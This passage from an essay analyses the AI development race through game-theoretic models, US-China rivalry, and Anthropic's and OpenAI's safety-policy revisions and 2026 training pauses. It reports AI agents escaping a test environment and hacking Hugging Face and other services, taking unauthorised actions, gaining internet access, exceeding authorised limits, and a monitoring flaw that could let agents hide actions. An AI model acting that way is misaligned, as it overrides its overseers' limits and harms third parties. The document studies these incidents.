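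These two additions correspond to premises 4 and 5. In the model, if the companies kept ignoring most of the danger they caused but had nothing to gain from arriving first, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If they kept competing but counted all the danger they caused, it would fall to 33%. The premises interact because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives every private reason for speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, ignoring the danger to others explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does, on average.

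Racing companies lose some of the benefit of extra safety work because they respond by speeding up capability research. If all three raised safety work from 5% to 25% of their computing power while racing, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on research, it would be 4%. If only one company slowed to the common pace, its rivals would cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

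One unexpected result of the model is that if every company published all its findings at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without having to agree on one. None could get ahead, and each would have to take full account of the shared danger its research added to. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model also leaves out misuse, which published research could make easier.

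These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model takes them as given. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make that choice sensible. The model can therefore show what would explain a fast race, but it is not evidence that companies are in one. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would lead companies to spend that share. And if safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

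A shared danger can also be enough to stop a race. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), whose work Gan summarises, study two firms that choose how fast to advance while a single hazard threatens both. The firms keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. This matches the developer who refuses a 15% chance of death but accepts 8%. Moderate dangers may therefore do more harm in total than extreme ones, since companies would run a moderate risk repeatedly.

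Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have a harder time holding back when their capabilities are hidden from each other. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowing more about rivals' capabilities increases the danger. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to overtake it. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back, and speed up if it isn't. Real companies are closer to these firms, though they too may learn of a breakthrough too late to respond.

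According to Gan's summary, the 2026 paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts some of it towards speed. Risk also rises with the number of companies in Gan's own model, where each new company brings its own computing power. The two models support the view that more competitors mean more danger under quite different assumptions, but this evidence is theoretical.

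### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Everything so far assumes that a developer would gain by racing even if its rivals held back. Some people who worry about AI doubt this. They think nobody wants to race towards a disaster, and developers do so only because they expect others to. If they are right, trust between developers might be enough to stop the race.

Game theorists call these cases the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The ten boat owners face a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can go after a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, but a hunter whose partner leaves goes hungry.

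Changing the amount of danger can turn one game into the other. Suppose two developers compete for $1 million. They split it if they move at the same pace, and otherwise the faster one gets it all. If anyone races, there is a chance that everyone dies, and that chance is the same whether one or both race. As in the earlier example, each developer values her own life at $10 million. The table shows the expected result for one of them.

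| What happens | 2% chance of catastrophe | 8% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| She races, her rival doesn't | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Both race | $300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Her rival races, she doesn't | −$200,000 | −$800,000 |

At 2%, she does better by racing whatever her rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 8%, she does better by matching her rival's choice, so it is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other at 5%. Even at 8%, holding back is the better choice only if she thinks her rival is more than 62.5% likely to do the same.

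The two developers may also disagree about the risk. A developer who puts it at 8% will hold back if she trusts her rival, but one who puts it at 2% will race however trustworthy her rival is. Once the first developer sees this, she will race too. Trust cannot prevent such a race, but agreeing on the size of the risk might.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is firmly on the prisoner's dilemma side. This working paper gives five conditions for what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy:

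1. Several independent parties each make their own choice.
2. Each can show restraint or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Nobody can easily enforce restraint.

Given the first two conditions, Dasdan proves that everybody seeking an advantage is the only stable outcome, and a lasting one, if and only if the other three also hold. The proof is short because it rests mostly on the third condition. If seeking an advantage is always better, nobody will show restraint without enforcement. The more important question is whether the conditions describe AI.

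The first, second and fifth conditions are fairly safe. Many companies and countries develop AI, their speed puts pressure on one another, and it is hard to check what someone is training on distant computers. For the third, Dasdan argues that a developer whose rivals hold back can take the market by pressing on, and that one whose rivals press on must keep up or become obsolete. But Dasdan's defence of the fourth condition undermines this. To show that even a likely winner should prefer shared restraint to a race, Dasdan argues that winning a hasty race has a negative expected value, because the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system. If that is true, a developer whose rivals were all holding back would lose by racing, which contradicts the third condition and makes the situation a stag hunt. The argument still works if developers underestimate the danger, because they would then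 race for a prize that isn't worth having. Dasdan admits that the more doubtful part of the case is whether developers take catastrophic risk into account. If they ignore it, Dasdan expects the race to continue and to waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for talent.

Bank runs do not belong on the paper's list of tragedies, because restraint can be stable. The paper includes them because a depositor gains by withdrawing if others might do so, but she has no reason to withdraw if nobody else does. Governments largely ended runs by ordinary depositors with deposit insurance, which removed the fear of being last in the queue without forbidding withdrawals. This precedent is encouraging if fear drives the AI race, but less useful if greed does.

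Dasdan cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that rivalry overwhelms restraint. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. The case shows how fast an arms race can move, but the two countries were already at war and had far less reason to hold back than companies competing for customers.

Players in the laboratory race copied each other's recklessness, which suggests that their expectations of a rival mattered to them. Yet more than half their moves were unsafe, even when both would have gained far more from mutual restraint. Unlike the two players, companies know each other's names, hire each other's staff and meet repeatedly, which could help them. Judging from my example of two developers, whose numbers are invented, it is probably a mistake to give the AI race a single label. The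 same companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma over a slightly risky release and in a stag hunt over a very dangerous one, and a company with a safe product and a small rival may be in neither.

### Rivalry between states

Unlike rival companies, the United States and China share no legal system that could bind them, and many people in Washington regard AI as a contest between the two. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States try to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

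Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between countries to build superintelligence would be dangerous in three ways. The country that starts the race could lose it. The race could lead to war, if one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, or if both handed military decisions to machines to save time. The winner could also lose control of the AI it had built.

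Rivalry makes the third danger worse by weakening safety. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment work and to draw money and people away from it. Governments would also keep more secrets, which would make it harder for scientists in the two countries to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. Even if most governments were careful, the least cautious one might decide the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

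National loyalty, a form of self-interest on behalf of a country, may also make people accept risks they would refuse for money. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. In Armstrong's terms, their enmity is close to 1.

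Some people argue instead that the more responsible country should race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of the lead for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, because a team with a large enough lead can take every precaution and still win. But the teams in its model can't change their capabilities, whereas a country that tries to pull ahead gives its rival a reason to speed up. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States would have to reach superintelligence before China tried to stop it, and then intimidate or disarm a nuclear power. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that desire in the Trump administration, which has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

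There are reasons to doubt the most alarming of these scenarios. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either attacking the other over an activity that still looks harmless. Many officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to go to war over it but also more careless about its risks.

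It is also unclear whether the United States and China are racing. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Some of them work in the technology industry, which benefits if Congress fears China more than it fears AI. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

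Public behaviour is limited evidence of whether a country is racing, because a government with a secret programme would try to look relaxed. But if the United States and China are in something like a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, mistaken talk of a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues fear that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start once enough Americans say that it is.

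## How AI companies have acted under commercial pressure

The race models predict that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, will refuse binding limits while their rivals have none, and will slow down only briefly unless their rivals do too. If premise 4 is also right, developers will worry most about dangers that would hurt the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal about their own decisions in 2025 and 2026, so these predictions can be compared with what they did.

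### The cost of waiting

In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, according to Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Valuations that high depend mostly on future profits. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that the companies therefore feel pressure to keep producing better models. They also have to keep customers from switching to models with published weights, which can be cheaper to run.

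Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over the next five years. Spending on that scale makes delay expensive. If a company pays $50 billion for computers that it expects to use for five years, they cost it about $27 million a day whether it uses them or not, so two idle weeks would waste about $380 million. A company that halts one training run can usually find other work for the machines, which lowers the cost, but it may also lose customers to a rival that didn't stop.

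Investors seem to have noticed when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together and several rivals agreed. AI shares fell over the following week. Martin says AI investment may amount to as much as 2.5% of US output next year, so a setback for these companies would probably affect the whole economy. That gives governments their own reason to oppose a pause, and Donald Trump has repeated that he won't slow AI down.

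Many employees of AI companies hold shares or stock options (the right to buy shares later at a fixed price). The people best placed to notice a danger can therefore lose money if their company stops to deal with it.

AI companies haven't always given in to commercial pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay the company's listing. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in the second half of November.

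### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety commitment that no law enforces. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and tied each to a set of safeguards. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it was scaling up faster than it could meet its own safety procedures. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company could deploy or even store a model only if it was far enough from the danger thresholds or the stricter safeguards were ready.

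Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
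- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- The strictest safeguards were beyond any one company. RAND, a research organisation, has described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic adds that it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that it preferred to admit the problem.

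The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is premise 5, stated by a company that is subject to it and has a commercial reason to believe it. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because it expected pressure from careless rivals, before any had forced it to choose.

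Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

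In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team far ahead behaves much as the first promise describes, and the second promise is one a player in a stag hunt would make. Neither covers a close race against a rival who is careless or whose precautions outsiders can't judge, where the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in such a race, and says it would strongly consider doing so. But it also decides for itself whether it still has a lead, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that it doesn't.

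Anthropic may also justify a release by its marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If every company reasons this way, the combined risk can be much larger than the risk any one of them reports. Suppose three companies each release a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 27%. If any one of them held back, it would fall only to 19%, so each can truthfully report that its own model adds 8 points. Anthropic has set some limits on its use of this argument. When a decision depends heavily on it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve. When Anthropic relies on the argument at a time of high industry-wide risk, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

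### How much the change matters

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked because it contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI, traces that clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Since February 2026 the lower safeguards have been the default, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Each change made it easier for Anthropic to cite its rivals as a reason to carry on.

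Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that impression. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. One critic replied in the comments that Anthropic had plainly presented the policy as unconditional, which made the move to a conditional one "massive". The critic has a good point about trust, because outsiders relied on the promise as Anthropic presented it, and few would have studied a footnote.

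Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a halt. A strict pledge can therefore discourage a company from looking for danger, the same weakness Carlsmith saw in developers testing their own products. They worry most that other companies, 11 of which had adopted similar frameworks, will copy the retreat without the new disclosures.

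Those disclosures include a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, nearly three months ahead of target. This is evidence that Anthropic doesn't set such goals only for show, but it chose the goal and judged the result itself. It must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Since July it has had to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, whereas it previously showed them to all staff with regular clearance.

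Anthropic hasn't lowered the safeguards it already had, and nobody can say what it would have done under the old pledge. The episode is still strong evidence for premise 5, because a company that had presented itself as unusually careful decided that it couldn't promise to stop if others didn't.

Anthropic's reasoning also gives it grounds to lobby for regulation, since a rule that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic says it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge every relevant developer's safety arguments. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that its advocacy did less than this reasoning called for, though they acknowledged that the political climate was hostile. A company's support for regulation is easy to misread, because rules it already meets burden it little and may burden its rivals heavily. Support for a rule that would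 delay the company's own next model would be more convincing.

### OpenAI's allowance for careless rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had updated its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm wouldn't rise meaningfully, and still keep its safeguards more protective.

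The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than its rival's, but it also makes OpenAI's minimum depend on what the rival does. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous system at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the rival. The third condition might prevent this, but the more dangerous the rival's system is, the easier it is to argue that weakening OpenAI's safeguards adds little risk.

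Critics objected to the clause at the time, according to Fortune (2025), and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update followed reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since it released GPT-4. OpenAI says the update tightened the framework by setting clearer thresholds and requiring the company to report on its safeguards. That may be true even though the clause lets OpenAI relax its rules.

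### Staff who left and staff whom OpenAI dismissed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic before he had been there long enough to keep his stock options. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. He had given up money to say so, which makes it hard to doubt that he meant it but doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

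Martin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, echoed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. So a person with a similar fear could be inside or outside the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, told Mills that people still inside the companies keep asking themselves, "Are we the good guys?" Some of them presumably believe that a replacement would be less careful. Each may be right, but by staying they collectively keep the companies staffed.

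Resignations are weak evidence about how a company behaves, because a few people leave every large employer and those who leave in protest make the news. A dispute at OpenAI is better evidence of the pressures. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of giving an outside safety researcher details of its model designs, after an article described a design for its Astra model that makes its reasoning harder for people to follow.

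OpenAI says that the three researchers broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been arguing inside the company that some new designs would make AI more capable but also harder to understand or control. In an open letter quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, they warned that such dismissals were "chilling the open culture" of the company. Wang fears that employees will be too afraid to speak frankly to auditors.

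Nobody outside OpenAI can yet settle who is right. Either way, the designs are valuable in the race between AI companies, and they are also what an outside safety researcher would need to know about. Anthropic faces the same conflict. In October it agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to its systems much like an employee's, but it told its own staff not to share model architectures with them. Rivalry can thus weaken outside oversight even at a company that has agreed to it.

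### The pauses of 2026

However, the companies did stop on several occasions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and four other services. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own agents had taken unauthorised actions. The table lists what each company then held back.

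| Company | What it stopped | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Lasted two weeks in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of that kind | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
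| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and the riskier training environments | Its three incidents | Training environments paused for several weeks, with most training back by 1 September |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model that gained limited internet access in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Shelved |
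| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Moved from November to January 2027 |

OpenAI said it wanted time to raise its standards. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", it said in a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a wider tightening as its models improved. At the same briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar developments elsewhere.

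Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued during OpenAI's August pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes Anthropic's pause as similarly partial. According to Fortune (2026), both companies had traced their agents' misconduct partly to their training environments. They stopped the kind of work they held responsible, as a company trying to fix the fault would, when a cheaper measure could have produced a reassuring headline.

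Amodei announced Anthropic's longer delay on 30 November. He called it precautionary and said no "safety or security incident" had caused it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company wanted at least six weeks to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards before it began training, and it moved dozens of employees from building models to security and monitoring. Amodei said the company might wait longer if he wasn't satisfied by January.

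### Restraint, reaction or self-protection

The pauses could have been restraint against the companies' commercial interests, a response to incidents that had already become public, or a way to protect the companies' reputations and avoid lawsuits. These explanations overlap, since worry about harm and worry about lawsuits may lead to the same decision, but they predict different behaviour.

The timing of the summer pause fits the second explanation only in part. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. But OpenAI found Astra's hacking abilities in its own tests and announced them before the model had harmed anyone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities. Help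 Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives both the attack and the Astra findings as causes of the August measures, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

An agent that hacks strangers exposes its owner to lawsuits, criminal inquiries and angry customers, so even a purely selfish company would stop it. Few firms would buy an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Premise 4 concerns harm whose consequences never reach the person who caused it, and none of the 2026 incidents was clearly of that kind. It would be much better evidence of restraint if a company held back a profitable, obedient model because the model would harm people who could neither sue nor complain.

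The delays were also short. The incident behind OpenAI's September pause happened on the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India, so that halt lasted 11 days at most. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a month after it said it had paused some of the work. In Gan's model, by contrast, a common rule would slow the companies by years. The short pauses may have been enough to repair the faults, in which case longer ones would have added little. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they were enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired those affecting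 its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

The timing of OpenAI's August pause goes against the race models. OpenAI announced it before Anthropic had said publicly that it was pausing too, so it had no public assurance that its closest rival would also lose time. The two pauses probably overlapped, apparently by accident, which would have limited how far either company fell behind. Players in the laboratory race copied each other's recklessness, and companies may also copy caution once they see it.

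Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain as a reaction, because Amodei says nothing went wrong. It came within days of the listing, when new shareholders might have objected, but the shares rose 8% to $99, according to the Financial Times report that HuffPost Greece cites. A single rise proves little, because share prices move for many reasons. But if investors reward caution because they fear a disaster or a lawsuit more than a late model, then competition penalises caution less than premise 5 implies. The rise also makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice, since the company may have lost little by it.

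Shortly before the listing, Anthropic also announced that it was activating part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief AI-written Swedish item based on the Financial Times. The timing could suggest candour, because a company about to sell shares has reason to avoid bad news, or legal caution, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risks, meanwhile condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

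Outsiders could judge these decisions better if companies stated in advance what would make them stop, let an independent body confirm the repairs, and disclosed what they lost by delaying. Anthropic's original pledge did the first, though imperfectly, and the company withdrew it in February. The November decision will be tested if, in January, OpenAI is training its next model and Anthropic's own staff say the new protections aren't ready. Anthropic will then have to choose between waiting alone and starting anyway.

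## How many small decisions to use AI can reduce human control

A model's customers decide what work to give it. A hospital manager has it sort referrals, a ministry has it answer complaints, and a student asks it for advice that she would once have asked a friend for. None of these people is taking the kind of gamble that a developer with a dangerous model takes, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that millions of such choices could leave people with no say in their own future. They call this loss of influence gradual disempowerment. It could happen without a single takeover or any plot to seize power, even if the AI does exactly what each customer asks.

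### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, cultures and states give most people a fair amount of what they want. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes, enforce laws and pass on ideas. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

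In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a commuter's coffee because they want wages, and she can afford it because somebody pays for her work too. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what wage earners want. People have found new jobs when machines took over old ones, but those machines did narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take the new jobs as well.

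Governments need people in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Forethought's warning about states that live off taxes on AI companies therefore applies even if no leader is plotting a coup.

The argument about culture is harder to assess. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would eventually die out. AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work could keep such a belief alive. An early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines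 of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and most companies now adjust their commercial models to prevent this behavior, so people can still remove a pattern when they notice and dislike it.

People might not notice that they are losing influence, because they could be getting richer at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people live comfortably but decide less and less, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. An AI that replaces workers earns money for its owners, who are people, so one would expect power to pass to shareholders before it passed to machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, and that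 some systems may in effect come to own themselves. They also point out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the comparison shows only that owning property doesn't guarantee influence.

### An insurer that stops checking

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that don't.

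Suppose ten insurers each have 100,000 customers and earn €15 a year from each, for a yearly profit of €1.5 million. An AI decides on claims, and human assessors check every refusal. The checks cost €10 per customer a year, which pays for about 20 assessors at each insurer. One insurer lets its assessors go. It cuts its premium by €6, keeps the other €4 and draws 30,000 customers away from its rivals, so its profit rises to €2.47 million. The others lose customers and do the same. Once all ten have stopped checking, competition lowers premiums by the full €10, and each insurer is back to earning €1.5 million. An insurer that wanted its assessors back would have to charge €10 more than everyone else, or match their price and earn €500,000.

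Customers may not be better off. Suppose that for every 200 customers, the assessors used to prevent one wrongful refusal of a €3,000 claim each year. Without them, the average customer saves €10 a year on her premium but loses €15 to wrongful refusals. She can see the premium when she chooses a policy, but she can't see the refusals. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes the same point about accidents in general, which could become more common if AI makes more errors than people but costs less.

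A regulator could deal with hidden errors by making insurers publish them, but the worry about disempowerment would remain even if the AI made no errors. Every insurer would then be right to drop the checks, and customers would be right to buy the cheaper policy. But 200 people would have lost their wages and their power to strike, and no assessor could object if a manager told the AI to be stricter with people who rarely appeal. In the dice experiments, people refused to cheat far more often than GPT-4 did. Each insurer counts the money it saves and ignores its small contribution to the wider loss of human influence, much like the client in Grace's example who hires an AI lawyer.

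An insurer's decision to have AI assess claims gets harder to reverse. Students who expect AI to do this work will train for something else, and after a few years an insurer that wanted human assessors might not find any. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can start before the AI is good enough to do the job.

The example leaves out customers who would pay extra for a guarantee that a person will read their claim. One or two insurers could probably survive by serving them, so the pressure wouldn't necessarily eliminate every human job. It would still eliminate most of them, and a small market for human service gives workers in general little leverage.

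### Why other institutions may not come to the rescue

Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions restrain each other, as when governments stop companies that go too far, but they point out that companies also influence governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway lawmakers and public opinion. The example is less bleak than they suggest, because governments did eventually restrict tobacco, though it took a long time.

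A remedy for one loss of control can also cause another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the state, which no longer needs their work or taxes. If the state instead tries to protect culture by regulating what AI may say, it gains power over what citizens read. This seems to me the strongest part of the argument, because it applies to the remedies most people would think of first.

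Officials have their own reasons to adopt AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which AI allocates public resources and human judgement looks slow and costly by comparison, so institutions "rationally optimize it away". Governments also fear falling behind, since a country that kept people in charge of its army or economic planning might lose ground to one that didn't.

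Bales considers how harms from AI could make each other worse. AI might spread disinformation, lower wages and help attackers break into computers, and a country coping with one of these is less able to cope with the others. He makes the fairly mild assumptions that no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless goals. But he deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as its use by defenders against hackers, and compares his method to NASA engineers listing what could go wrong with a mission. This method is good for finding dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

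Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing revenue from AI to subsidise human participation. They expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps, since companies have more reason to get round a rule the more money it costs them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control.

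### Models that learn to mislead customers

So far the insurer's AI has stayed the same while the people around it left. Companies will also keep adjusting their AI to win customers, and this may change how it behaves. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small models whose weights anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. (Moloch is a nickname for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.)

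Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles, with two versions of each text. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

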